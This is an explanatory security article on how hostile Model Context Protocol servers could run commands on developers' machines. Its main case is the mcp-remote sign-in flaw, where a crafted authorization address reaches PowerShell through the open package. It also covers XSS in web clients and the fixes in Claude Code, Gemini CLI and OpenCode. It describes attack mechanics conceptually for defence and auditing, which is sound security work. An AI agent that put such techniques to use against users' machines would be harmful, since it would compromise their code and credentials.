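# Remote code execution through agent tool servers: how a malicious server can run code on a connected developer's machine, and how to prevent it

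## How AI agents connect to tool servers, and what a hostile server could gain

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands, and uses outside tools such as databases or issue trackers. Agents can connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. "Client" can mean either the AI application that uses the tools or the part of that application that communicates with one particular server.

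Several clients and accessory programs trusted what a server sent them too much, so a hostile server could run an attacker's commands on the developer's computer. This is called remote code execution (RCE) because the attacker runs code on the machine from elsewhere. A hostile server is any server an attacker controls. The attacker may have built it for the purpose, may have taken over a server that developers already used, or may be impersonating one on the network.

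Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released the protocol on 25 November 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, presented the protocol as a replacement for the custom connector that every data source had needed. In the first working version, the Claude Desktop application ran the servers as processes on the user's computer, according to Willison (2024) in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A revision dated 26 March 2025 added a way for users to sign in to remote servers, according to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2025), the project that maintains the standard. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, dropped the standing sessions between client and server and tightened the sign-in. In announcing it, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month, which measures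 activity rather than the number of developers who run a client.

### Local servers, remote servers and proxies

A tool server can run locally on the developer's machine or remotely, where the client reaches it over a network. The Model Context Protocol transport specification defines two standard ways of connecting. In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a process, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output (the text channels that an operating system gives every program). In the HTTP transport, the server already runs independently, and the client sends messages as web requests to a single address.

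Local servers can also use HTTP. Unlike a stdio server, a local HTTP server may be reachable from a web page open in the developer's browser through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which machine a domain name points to. The specification therefore requires servers to check which site each request came from.

In the Model Context Protocol architecture, one application usually runs several clients at once, and each client connects to its own server. A developer with ten servers configured has to trust all ten, because one malicious server may be enough to compromise the machine.

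For a local server, most of that trust goes into a few lines of a configuration file. The entry below follows the pattern in a Model Context Protocol tutorial for Claude Desktop users, and it gives the agent access to one folder of files:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/Users/ana/projects"
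      ]
    }
  }
}
```

- `mcpServers` opens the list of servers that the client should start.
- `files` is a label, which the client displays to the user.
- `command` names the program to start. Here it is `npx`, a tool that downloads a JavaScript package if the machine lacks it and then runs it.
- `-y` answers "yes" in advance to the question whether to install the package.
- The next line names the package, and so decides whose code runs.
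- The last line is the folder in which the server should work.

Whoever writes these lines chooses a program, and the client runs it. The folder on the last line is an argument passed to the server. The operating system does not enforce it, so it limits access only if the server's own code follows it. According to the tutorial, the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation that the user can. Claude Desktop also asks for approval before each tool call, but that approval covers only what the model requests from the server, not what the server's code does on its own. The command can also run more than once, because a client should restart a server process that exits unexpectedly, according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026).

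Some clients support only stdio or make remote connections awkward, so developers use a proxy, a local program that looks like a local server to the client and forwards everything to a remote one. A common choice is mcp-remote. Claris' *Claude Desktop*, a help page for users of the FileMaker database, tells them to paste in an entry much like the one for files, except that the package is mcp-remote and the last argument is a web address. The client starts the proxy and communicates with it over stdio, while the proxy handles the web connection and the sign-in. Data from the remote server therefore reaches a process that runs under the developer's own account.

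### An ordinary sign-in to a remote server

A stdio server takes its credentials from its environment, meaning named values that the client passes to the process at the start. A remote server may instead ask the user to sign in. MCP borrows the procedure from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user at some service without ever seeing the user's password. OAuth separates the server that holds the tools from the authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues access tokens. One company may run both. The steps, as the Model Context Protocol authorization specification sets them out, run like this:

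1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it with the HTTP status "401 Unauthorized". A header in the refusal may give the address of a metadata document. If it does not, the client looks for the document at standard locations on the server's own domain.
2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more authorization servers, and picks one.
3. The client fetches a second document, this time from the authorization server. It contains the authorization endpoint, which is the page where the user will sign in, and the token endpoint, where the client will later collect its token.
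4. The client obtains an identifier for itself. Its developer may have registered it beforehand or published a description of it on the web, or the client may register on the spot, a method that the July 2026 revision deprecated.
5. The client invents a one-time secret, adds a fingerprint of it to the authorization endpoint's address along with other details of the request, and opens the result in the user's browser.
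6. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser on to a callback address, which for a desktop program is usually an address on the user's own machine where the client is listening. A short-lived code travels with it.
7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the token endpoint and receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

This is similar to clicking "sign in with" a large provider on a shopping site, except that the shop's programmers chose the providers in advance. An MCP client gets the sign-in addresses when it connects, from a server it may never have connected to before.

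| Value | Who supplies it | What the client does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the first metadata document | The tool server, or the client by a fixed rule | Fetches it |
| List of authorization servers | The tool server | Picks one and contacts it |
| Authorization endpoint | The authorization server | Opens it on the user's machine |
| Token endpoint | The authorization server | Sends it the code and the secret |
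| One-time secret and callback address | The client | Uses them to tie the reply to its own request |
| Code and access token | The authorization server | Stores the token and sends it with each request |

An attacker who runs the tool server can list an authorization server that they also control. The attacker then supplies every value in the table that the client does not generate itself. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore treats all the addresses that the client fetches during discovery, including the authorization endpoint, as ones a malicious server could control. This risk has existed since the protocol introduced sign-in. Under the first version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the client looked for a single metadata document on the tool server's domain and opened the browser at the address it found there.

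The specification does require checks on these documents, but they guard against a different attack. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires a client to discard an authorization server's metadata if the issuer it names (the server's identity) differs from the one the client looked up. This stops an attacker's server from passing itself off as an honest one, but an attacker's server that gives its own true name passes the check. The July 2026 revision added a second comparison of the issuer, on the reply that comes back through the browser. By then the client has already opened the authorization endpoint, so the check comes too late if opening that address causes the damage. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. They are meant to identify the authority behind a sign-in,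 not to make a hostile address safe to open.

### Processes, shells and command injection

To see how opening an address could do damage, it helps to know the two ways in which one program can start another.

A process is a running program. The direct way to start one is to give the operating system the program's name and a separate list of arguments. The configuration entry for the file server has this form. The new process receives each argument as one whole piece of text, whatever characters it contains.

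The indirect way goes through a shell, such as bash on Linux or `cmd.exe` on Windows. A shell is a program that splits a line of text into commands and runs them, and it gives certain characters a special meaning to do this. Programmers like shells because a single line can do a lot.

Command injection happens when a program passes input to a shell as data and the shell runs part of it as a command. Suppose a program asks for a visitor's name, puts it after `echo Hello`, and passes the line to a Unix shell, where `echo` prints text. If the visitor types `Ana`, the shell prints "Hello Ana". If the visitor types `Ana; date`, the shell prints the greeting and then runs `date`, which prints today's date, because a semicolon separates commands. Printing the date is harmless, but the visitor could have named any program that the program's account is allowed to run.

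If the programmer had started `echo` directly and passed the name as an argument, the second visitor would have seen only a greeting with a semicolon in it. The programmer would not have needed to filter any characters from the name, because no interpreter would have read it.

Passing a web address to a shell is particularly risky because ampersands separate the parameters in an address, but an unquoted ampersand ends a command in both bash and `cmd.exe`. The address in a sign-in request has several parameters, so a shell may treat part of even a legitimate address as a new command. A programmer who notices this may add quotation marks, see that the browser opens properly, and move on. But testing with legitimate addresses doesn't show whether the quotation marks will hold against an address written to break out of them.

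### What a developer's account holds

A remote server that stays within the protocol receives only what the client sends it, mostly tool call arguments and the sign-in token. It can also return misleading text, but that danger depends on how the model responds. With code execution, the attacker does not need to influence the model. The attacker's program runs with the developer's permissions and can do serious harm without administrator rights.

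Code that a hostile server runs on a developer's machine can read the source code there, including an employer's unpublished work, and change it before the next commit. Many developers keep SSH keys, which open other computers and code-hosting accounts, in their home directory, and cloud providers' command-line tools often store credentials there as well. MCP adds more credentials. The Claude Desktop tutorial, for instance, shows a second entry with the API key for a search service in plain text in the configuration file. Tokens from earlier sign-ins to other servers must also be stored somewhere.

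Publishing rights may be the worst of these to lose. A developer who maintains a public package often has a token on the machine for releasing new versions. An attacker with that token can publish their own version, which will run on the computers of people who have never used MCP. An attacker can reach much less through a client confined to a container with one project in it than through one running in an ordinary desktop session, where a local server using the stdio transport runs by default.

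### Three routes to a command

A malicious server can embed commands in the authorization endpoint it sends in its metadata. If the client or proxy passes that address to a shell to open the browser, the shell can run those commands on the developer's machine. The mcp-remote proxy had this flaw.

An attacker can also misuse the local helper service that some MCP tools run alongside the client to start stdio servers on request. The service runs whatever command it receives, so anyone whose requests it accepts can run code on the machine. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which a hostile sign-in address runs a script inside a web-based client, and the script then uses the client's credentials to send commands to the helper.

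Finally, an outsider may be able to set the command that starts a local server, for example through a one-click installation that fills in the configuration entry. The client then runs the program named in the entry, as the stdio transport intends, so the attack doesn't require an interpreter to misread any input. Maintainers and security researchers therefore disagree about whether this is a flaw in the software.

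## Following a server's reply to the command line: the mcp-remote flaw

In versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of the mcp-remote proxy, a hostile server could put commands in the sign-in address it sent, and on Windows the proxy would run them. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-6514 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), published on 9 July by JFrog, which makes software for managing and securing packages, traces the flaw through the code. JFrog researcher Or Peles found it, according to the company's short advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025).

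The proxy was already widely used. JFrog points to instructions for it in Cloudflare's documentation, an Auth0 integration guide and a Hugging Face blog post. A developer who followed these instructions chose only the server's address, and the server's side supplied the sign-in addresses.

### The path through the code

JFrog connected mcp-remote to a server that it controlled and followed the server's replies through the program:

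1. The user saves the configuration entry or restarts the client. The client runs `npx`, which starts mcp-remote with the server's address as an argument.
2. mcp-remote sends its first request using the official TypeScript SDK, a library of ready-made MCP code. JFrog's server answers "401 Unauthorized".
3. The SDK asks for the document that lists authorization servers. JFrog's server refuses this request too. The SDK logs a warning and treats the tool server itself as the authorization server.
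4. The SDK fetches the sign-in metadata from there. JFrog's reply contains a crafted authorization endpoint among otherwise ordinary values.
5. The SDK registers the client at another address from the same reply. JFrog's server gives a valid answer so that the procedure continues.
6. The SDK parses the authorization endpoint with JavaScript's built-in `URL` class, adds the parameters of the sign-in request, and hands the result back to mcp-remote.
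7. mcp-remote turns the result back into text, prints it with a request to visit the page, and passes it to `open`, a widely used package that opens an address or file in the system's default application.
8. On Windows, `open` places the address in a PowerShell command and runs it. PowerShell is a shell and scripting language that comes with Windows.

The attack doesn't depend on the refusal in step 3. An attacker could instead name their own authorization server, but refusing means they don't have to run one.

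mcp-remote prints the address but opens it immediately, without waiting for the user to respond. The user never reaches a sign-in page, so the habit of inspecting such pages before typing a password would have given no protection.

The sign-in code in mcp-remote and the SDK calls the `open` package, and only that package's Windows code uses PowerShell. Someone reading either project's own source code would not have found the flaw without also knowing how `open` worked.

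### Why a valid URL could still run commands

Parsing text as a URL looks like a safety check, and it does reject some input. These four lines show what JavaScript's parser does with harmless text:

```js
new URL("no address at all")                     // throws an error
new URL("https://example.com/sign in").href      // "https://example.com/sign%20in"
new URL("mailto:ana@example.com").protocol       // "mailto:"
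new URL("file:///Users/ana/notes.txt").protocol  // "file:"
```

The first line fails because the text has no scheme, the part before the colon that tells a computer how to open the address. The second succeeds, and the parser replaces the space with `%20` because a URL cannot contain a space there. The last two also succeed because both addresses are valid URLs, although one starts an email and the other points to a file on the user's own disk. A sign-in page needs `https`, or `http` for a test server on the same machine, but the SDK code that JFrog examined did not limit the endpoint to those schemes.

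Limiting the URL's scheme would not have been enough, because the parser escapes characters by URL rules and lets through some that have a special meaning in PowerShell.

On Windows in 2025, `open` wrote a one-line script consisting of the word `Start` followed by the address in double quotes. It encoded the script in base64, which represents text using only letters, digits and a few symbols, and started PowerShell with the encoded script as an argument. The encoding ensured that stray quotation marks could not garble the script on its way to PowerShell. But PowerShell decodes the script before running it, so it interpreted the address in its original form.

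The double quotes caused the problem. PowerShell evaluates any expression inside a double-quoted string, which can be a command, and inserts the result. It leaves expressions in a single-quoted string alone, but a programmer who uses single quotes still has to handle any single quotes in the address.

Veria Labs, a security company that found the same kind of flaw in other AI clients, confirms in *From MCP to Shell* (2025), from the source code of `open`, that the package built its Windows command this way. It also quotes the package's README, which offers no security guarantees and tells programmers who pass in untrusted input that "it's up to you to properly sanitize it". By that standard, the mistake was mcp-remote's. It's an understandable mistake, though, because the address arrives from an official SDK as a parsed URL object, which looks like something a library has already checked,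 and `open` has a harmless-sounding name and a simple job.

### From a calculator to full commands

JFrog's first working attack used a `file:` address that pointed to a program already on the Windows machine. JFrog chose the calculator, a customary harmless proof. PowerShell's `Start` can run programs as well as open web pages, so it ran the calculator despite the parameters the SDK had added to the end of the address.

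Starting a program this way gives the attacker little, because they can't pass it any arguments. Without them, a command interpreter, for example, just opens and waits for someone to type. JFrog therefore tried to run its own program from a shared folder on another computer. This worked, but Windows displayed a security warning first, so the attack would have needed a user who clicked through it.

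JFrog then placed a PowerShell expression inside an otherwise ordinary web address. PowerShell evaluated it and ran the program it named, again without arguments. The URL parser unintentionally limited the attack, because a command needs spaces to separate a program from its arguments. The parser rejected addresses with a space in the host name and changed spaces later in the address to `%20`.

That defence had a gap, because the parser's escaping depends on the address's scheme. The parser has rules for the parts of a web or file address and the characters each part allows. It has far fewer rules for a scheme it does not recognise, and may leave the text after the colon nearly unchanged. JFrog found a form of address that passed through the parser with its spaces intact, and PowerShell then ran a complete command with arguments JFrog had chosen. JFrog demonstrated this with a harmless command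 that wrote its output to a new file on the test machine.

JFrog's short advisory gives only the calculator example, so developers who had seen nothing else might easily have blocked `file:` addresses and left the more serious route open. Escaping spaces would have stopped the full commands but not the calculator. Accepting only web addresses and keeping the address out of PowerShell would have stopped both.

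### Less control on macOS and Linux

On macOS, the `open` package runs the system command of the same name, and on Linux it runs `xdg-open`. Both commands receive the address as an argument. JFrog reports that no shell is involved on these systems, so a shell expression in the address remains plain text.

The operating system determines how the address is handled, and a `file:` address can cause it to start a program. JFrog says that an attacker could run programs this way on macOS and Linux with limited control over their arguments, and that full commands "may be achievable" with further research. All the demonstrations in its report are on Windows, so the evidence for full remote code execution is much stronger there.

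Because of this difference, a maintainer testing on a Mac could trace the address through every line of code that runs there without encountering PowerShell. Public records of the flaw don't make the difference clear. GitLab, a code-hosting company, keeps its own database of advisories, and MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the CVE catalogue. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) and MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) list affected versions without mentioning that the consequences depend on the operating system. A Linux developer who reads either entry won't learn that JFrog achieved full control only on Windows.

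### Who could carry out the attack

An attacker had to be able to supply the reply that contains the sign-in address. JFrog describes two ways to do this.

The simpler way is to get the developer to connect to a server that the attacker runs or has hijacked. The developer might take the address from a public list of servers, or have used a legitimate server for months before the attacker took it over. Past use gives no protection because a server can respond to any request with "401 Unauthorized", which leads the client back to the sign-in.

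The other way works even if the server is not malicious, as long as the developer connects over plain HTTP. HTTP does not encrypt traffic or prove which computer is answering, so someone on the same local network may be able to intercept the connection and substitute their own replies, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. JFrog considers it likely inside local networks, because people tend to trust servers there and connect without encryption. That is plausible, but JFrog gives no data on how often developers connect this way.

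JFrog recommends updating mcp-remote, or else connecting only to trusted servers over HTTPS. Updating is much better. HTTPS stops someone on the network from altering a server's replies, but it doesn't protect against a hostile server, which can also use HTTPS. Trusting a server offers little protection if the developer can't tell when an attacker has taken it over.

Dropping the proxy does not remove the problem either, because the client then has to open the sign-in address itself. By the time JFrog published its report, Cursor, Windsurf and the paid versions of Claude Desktop could connect directly to remote servers. JFrog warned that clients that connect directly might have similar flaws, and Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* later described such flaws in many of these clients.

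JFrog called this the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" on the machine of a user who connects to an untrusted remote server. The scenario was real in the sense that JFrog attacked a published program in its normal configuration, but JFrog did not report any victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to the MITRE record on the day of publication, 9 July 2025. It recorded no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total. Because the assessment dates from that day, it can't rule out later attacks.

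Later accounts sometimes lose this distinction. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, presents the flaw as one of two real-world incidents that show how attackers have already exploited the protocol. The other involves malicious files that attackers placed in public GitHub repositories. For mcp-remote, the paper's evidence is the CVE entry, which records the flaw but not any use of it against a developer.

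### What the fix changed

Glen Maddern, mcp-remote's main maintainer, released version 0.1.16 on 17 June 2025, according to RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads*. That was 22 days before the flaw became public. The GitLab and MITRE entries both link the fix to a single source code change, commit 607b226, but neither describes what the commit changed.

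The check used in later versions is better documented. DepScope's *mcp-remote* lists a small package called strict-url-sanitise among the dependencies of a February 2026 release. According to DepScope's *strict-url-sanitise*, the package's source code is under the same account as mcp-remote, and it was first published on 26 June 2025. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote had come out nine days earlier, so the original fix cannot have used the published package, although it may have contained an early form of the same code. Veria Labs credits the package to Cloudflare.

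According to the README in UNPKG's *strict-url-sanitise*, the package does the following with an address:

- It refuses any scheme other than `http` and `https`.
- It refuses a host name that contains spaces or a PowerShell expression.
- It encodes special characters in the rest of the address, including the character that begins a PowerShell expression.

These rules stop each of JFrog's attacks. The package rejects the local program, the shared folder and the unrecognised scheme because none of them is a web address. If a real web address contains an expression, the package either rejects the address or encodes a character so that PowerShell no longer treats it as special. Unlike the SDK's parser, the package's check is designed to make the address safe for PowerShell, and its error message names `open()` as the destination.

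According to the README, the package is strict enough that it may reject some valid addresses, and its developers intend to relax it as people report examples. The package can also damage an address that it accepts. In one of the README's examples, a space in the path comes back as `%2520` where a browser would expect `%20`, apparently because the code escapes the address twice. A legitimate sign-in page with a space in its path might therefore fail to open. Since a user visits that page once per server, a failed sign-in does little harm compared with a compromised machine.

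DepScope shows that mcp-remote still depended on `open` in that February 2026 release, so the proxy was filtering the address and then passing it to the same package. The filter protects users only if it accounts for everything that `open`, and any program `open` starts, might do with the address.

### Auditing a client for the same kind of flaw

A developer can look for similar flaws in any client or proxy by tracing the server's replies as JFrog did:

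1. List every value that a server can set. Include the sign-in metadata, the registration reply, HTTP headers, error messages, tool names and descriptions, and the results of tool calls.
2. Follow each value until something finally uses it. Continue through libraries and system commands, and repeat the trace for each operating system that the program supports.
3. Flag every use that starts a process, opens a file or address, writes to disk or renders a page.
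4. For each flagged use, find the check that the value passes on the way and ask which interpreter the check protects. A check for valid URLs does not protect PowerShell, and a check written for PowerShell does not protect a web page.

Developers are most likely to leave gaps in the list itself. It helps to ask, as Shen and colleagues suggest, what an adversary can control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol. Their own breakdown includes tool descriptions, tool input formats, session state and authentication headers, but not the sign-in metadata. Someone working only from that breakdown could miss the field that caused the mcp-remote flaw, even though the catalogue cites the flaw as evidence.

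Upstash, a cloud database company, prints the sign-in metadata of its Context7 service, which has seven fields. Four contain addresses: the server's identity, the authorization endpoint, the token endpoint and the registration endpoint. The other three list the supported sign-in methods. The four addresses look alike, but the client opens only the authorization endpoint on the user's machine, so the trace has to follow each one separately.

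One fork of mcp-remote, whose code Glama publishes in its directory of MCP servers, searches the error message from a failed request for words such as "Unauthorized" or "Not Found" to decide whether to start a sign-in or switch to another transport. If the message quotes the server's reply, the server can influence that decision. This does little harm here, since a hostile server can ask for a sign-in anyway, but in another program the same check could let a server choose a less safe path. Using the numeric status code instead would remove the ambiguity.

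The fork prints the server's replies to the terminal, and in debug mode it also writes them to a log file. It converts most replies to JSON, which escapes control characters, but prints some error messages unchanged. Control characters in those messages could change what the terminal displays, for instance by hiding a line. Full replies in the log may also contain private data.

The fork names its log and credential files after a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the server's address, so a server cannot choose where the program writes. The page the user sees after signing in is fixed text, with nothing from the server.

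The fork reads a saved file of registration details to find the port on which it last waited for the browser's reply, then uses that port again. Because the server takes part in registration, text that arrives during one run can influence the next. The fork converts the port to a number before using it, which leaves little room for abuse, but an audit that stopped when the program wrote the file would have missed this connection.

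A proxy passes most other values straight to the client. The fork compares tool names with a list of tools the user wants to hide and forwards the rest unchanged. Icons and links become dangerous only when a client displays or opens them, so the audit has to include the client. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* covers the reverse case, in which a server shows a sign-in page with a client's name, logo and address. It advises developers to sanitise all three before displaying them, and the same advice applies to a client that displays what a server sent.

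The table applies the procedure to six kinds of value. It covers what mcp-remote or its fork does and what a client behind it might do.

| Value from the server | Where it can end up | What to flag | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in address | The system's default application, in 2025 through PowerShell on Windows | Starts a process and opens an address | Accept only web addresses and open them without a shell |
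| Error text | Terminal, log file, the program's own decisions | Writes to disk in debug mode | Escape control characters and decide by status code |
| Tool names | The client's tool list and approval prompts | Any use in a command, file name or page | Display as plain text and never build a command from them |
| Icons | The client's window, perhaps after a download | Opens an address and renders content | Accept only expected image types and limit where they load from |
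| File names | The folder where a client saves a download | Writes to disk | Generate the name locally, as the fork does for its logs |
| Links | A page or chat window, then the browser | Renders a page and opens an address | Apply the same check as for sign-in addresses and show the real host |

Most of the uses in the table are normal for a client, so a flag means that a developer should review and test the check in front of that use. For the sign-in address, a simple first test is to pass a `mailto:` address to the function that opens the browser and confirm that the function refuses it before starting anything. Developers should run the tests on Windows as well as on their own system, and repeat them when a dependency such as `open` changes how it starts programs.

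## Opening a web address that a server supplied

At sign-in, a client has to show the user a web page whose address comes from the server's side. The mcp-remote proxy handled this badly on Windows, as did several better-known clients. Those clients' developers fixed the problem in different ways, and the fixes can be compared because researchers got past some of them.

### Harm without a shell

The worst attacks on mcp-remote used a shell, but an address can do damage without one. Desktop programs often open addresses with a function such as `webbrowser.open` in Python or `shell.openExternal` in Electron, a framework for building desktop applications with web technology. According to Obsidian Security, these functions are not themselves vulnerable to command injection. They pass the address to the operating system, which picks a program based on the scheme. They will therefore also open a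 `file` address, or an `smb` address that points to a file in a shared folder on another computer. If the file is a program, opening it may run it.

Obsidian Security found that Microsoft's code editor VS Code and the AI code editor Windsurf opened server-supplied addresses during sign-in. Obsidian used this to run a local file through Windsurf and a remote file through VS Code.

As in JFrog's tests of mcp-remote, an attacker has less control here than with a shell, and the operating system often shows a warning before it runs a file from a shared folder. But the warning is a weak safeguard. Obsidian Security argues that people click through such warnings out of fatigue, and points out that macOS runs some types of script file without asking.

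Web-based clients run in a browser tab and usually open the sign-in page with the browser function `window.open`. If a malicious server supplies an address that starts with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest as a script inside the client's own page. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

Veria Labs found this flaw in June 2025 in use-mcp, a Cloudflare library for building web clients, which had more than 36,000 downloads a week by that September. In Veria Labs' demonstration, a script in the sign-in pop-up rewrote the page that had opened it, which the browser allowed because it treated both windows as the same site. Obsidian Security found the same flaw in three web services and used it to take a cookie from Smithery.ai, user data from Lutra.ai and a token from Glue.ai.

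A stolen session gives the attacker access to the user's account on that service but not to the user's computer. The exception is a web client with a local helper that can start programs, such as Anthropic's MCP Inspector, where a script can use the helper to run commands.

### Checking the scheme

The simplest defence is to refuse any address whose scheme isn't `http` or `https`. This blocks `javascript:` addresses and those that point to local files or shared folders, without affecting legitimate servers.

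A client is safer if it lists the schemes it accepts rather than the ones it refuses. JFrog's most powerful attack on mcp-remote used a scheme that JavaScript's parser did not recognise, and no programmer can list every such scheme.

Anthropic changed the official TypeScript SDK to reject a list of dangerous schemes, such as `javascript:`. Veria Labs considers this the fix with the biggest impact, because MCP Inspector and many other tools use the SDK. The improvement was not "instant" across the ecosystem, as Veria Labs claims, because each application still had to adopt the new SDK version and its users then had to install the new release. Blocking script addresses also does little for desktop clients, where the danger comes from other schemes or from a shell.

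Neither kind of list covers the rest of the address, so an `https` address that contains a shell command passes both. Claude Code had this weakness.

### Claude Code's move from one shell to another

Claude Code is Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Anthropic doesn't publish the agent's source code, but the package users install contains the whole program in one compressed file, and Veria Labs read the sign-in code there.

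Version 1.0.53 already refused any address that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`. On Windows, however, it passed the address to `cmd.exe`, and Veria Labs used a web address to start the calculator. Anthropic switched to PowerShell in version 1.0.54, but Veria Labs adapted its address to PowerShell's rules and started the calculator again. Anthropic's final fix did not use a shell.

In simplified form, the three versions opened an address like this:

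```js
// 1.0.53: cmd.exe reads the address
execFile("cmd.exe", ["/c", "start", "", url]);

// 1.0.54: PowerShell reads the address
execFile("powershell.exe", ["-Command", `Start-Process "${url}"`], { shell: false });

// Final fix: no shell
execFile("rundll32", ["url,OpenURL", url]);
```

All three versions use `execFile`, a function in Node.js (the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser) that starts a program directly with a list of arguments. The PowerShell version also sets `shell: false`, but that only stops Node.js from adding a shell of its own, and PowerShell is itself a shell. A reviewer who searches the code for `shell: true` will miss both unsafe versions.

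Passing arguments as a list also gives less protection on Windows than on other systems. A Windows process receives its arguments as one line of text and parses it itself, and `cmd.exe` parses it by shell rules. An ampersand in the address can therefore end a command even when the programmer passed the address as a separate argument.

The final fix uses `rundll32`, a program that comes with Windows and runs functions from system libraries. Here it calls a function that opens an address in whichever program Windows has registered for it, and nothing along the way interprets the address as a command. The function also opens local files, though. Veria Labs says the fix removes the attack surface completely, but only because Claude Code already checked the address's scheme.

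The security company SentinelOne suggests enforcing a similar rule from outside the client. Its *CVE-2025-58062* covers a command injection flaw on Windows in openmcp-client, an MCP client for VS Code. The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 0.1.12. One of the workarounds SentinelOne lists is to block VS Code from starting shells, but few developers could work that way because the editor's built-in terminal runs a shell.

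### Escaping the address, and how `open` came to do it

A programmer who still opens addresses through a shell has to escape them, which means rewriting them so that the shell reads every character as plain text. Google did this for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. Gemini CLI had passed the sign-in address to `open`, the same package that mcp-remote used, so the address that worked against Claude Code 1.0.54 worked there too. Google replaced the package with its own code, which still used PowerShell but escaped single quotation marks.

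These four lines of PowerShell show why the kind of quotation mark matters:

```powershell
$city = "Rome"
"Weather in $city"   # prints: Weather in Rome
'Weather in $city'   # prints: Weather in $city
'It''s raining'      # prints: It's raining
```

Within single quotes, only another single quote can end the text, and doubling that quote makes it an ordinary character. An address should therefore stay plain text if every single quote in it is doubled and the whole address is put in single quotes.

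Veria Labs judges that Google's fix works but is "not a very robust fix". One reason for caution is that PowerShell also accepts curly single quotes as the end of a quoted string, so code that doubles only straight quotes can miss them. JavaScript's URL parser encodes curly quotes, which closes that gap for parsed addresses but not for unparsed text. Escaping rules also differ between shells. The documentation of *shell-quote*, a JavaScript library that escapes text for Unix shells, warns that its output is not valid for PowerShell or `cmd.exe`. It says that escaping text for `cmd.exe` has no general solution, and recommends passing a list of arguments to a function that uses no shell.

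Quoting mistakes can last for years, as one did in the `open` package. An early version used `cmd.exe` and stripped all double quotes from the address, because ampersands kept breaking commands. *Use PowerShell on Windows for improved reliability* (tim-stasse and Sorhus, 2020) switched the package to PowerShell in August 2020 and deprecated an option that encoded the address before use. Claude Code's developers made the same switch five years later. In both cases, PowerShell interpreted the address as `cmd.exe` had.

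According to GitHub's *Windows* (2021), the code was putting the address in double quotes by February 2021. It records a correction to how the package handled slashes, which changed how the quotes were written but kept them double.

In September 2020, GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-145* (2020) had already described this kind of flaw in a similar package, `opener`, which used `cmd.exe` on Windows and no shell on macOS or Linux. Although running commands was one of the package's intended uses, GitHub Security Lab argued that it was a security flaw if a crafted address could run a command when the program was only supposed to open a page.

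In 2023, a user named tripodsan reported the flaw in the `open` package in *OS command injection on windows when opening urls*. The report described an address that opened the browser and also started the calculator, and tripodsan asked for the package to escape addresses properly. The maintainer, Sindre Sorhus, pointed to the README, which makes callers responsible for handling untrusted input. He wrote that it was "almost impossible to make it entirely secure", but offered to merge improvements to the escaping.

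His position has some merit, since `open` is meant to open files and applications as well as web pages, and a package can't tell which of these a caller wants. But to escape an address correctly, a caller has to know which shell the package uses on each system and how it quotes the text. Those details changed in 2020 without any change in how callers used the package. The package was much better placed to escape addresses, though the caller was better placed to restrict the scheme.

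Version 11, released in November 2025, moved the escaping into the package. The release notes in NewReleases' *npm open 11.0.0* list "Fix PowerShell argument escaping" last among eight fixes and don't mention security. Socket's *powershell-utils* documents a small helper package from the same month that provides the technique as two functions. One encodes a whole script in base64, as earlier versions of `open` already did. The other doubles any single quotes in a value and then encloses it in single quotes, which those versions did not do.

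Version 11 still has two limits. It uses PowerShell on Windows, and, by design, it opens files and URLs with other schemes. A client that updates the package therefore still needs its own scheme check.

### OpenCode in 2026

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 GitHub stars, used the old version of `open` until September 2026. Pillar Security, which researches flaws in AI software, disclosed the resulting vulnerability on 19 October. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 allowed a hostile remote server to run code during sign-in on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows.

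In OpenCode 1.18.33, the developer, Anomaly, added a check that the address uses `http` or `https` and updated `open` to a version that quotes the address correctly. Pillar Security concluded that the `open` update fixed the vulnerability. The check does not stop this attack, because the command is inside an ordinary `https` address. Similarly, Claude Code 1.0.53 already had a scheme check, but Veria Labs's attack still succeeded.

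The fixed version of `open` had been available for about ten months by then. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) reports that OpenCode stayed on an older release but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that version 11 was a major release. JavaScript projects commonly accept small package updates automatically, but a developer has to choose to move to a new major version. A scanner that compared OpenCode's dependencies with the July 2025 CVE entry would not have prompted that move either, because the entry names mcp-remote as the vulnerable product, although the quoting mistake was in `open`.

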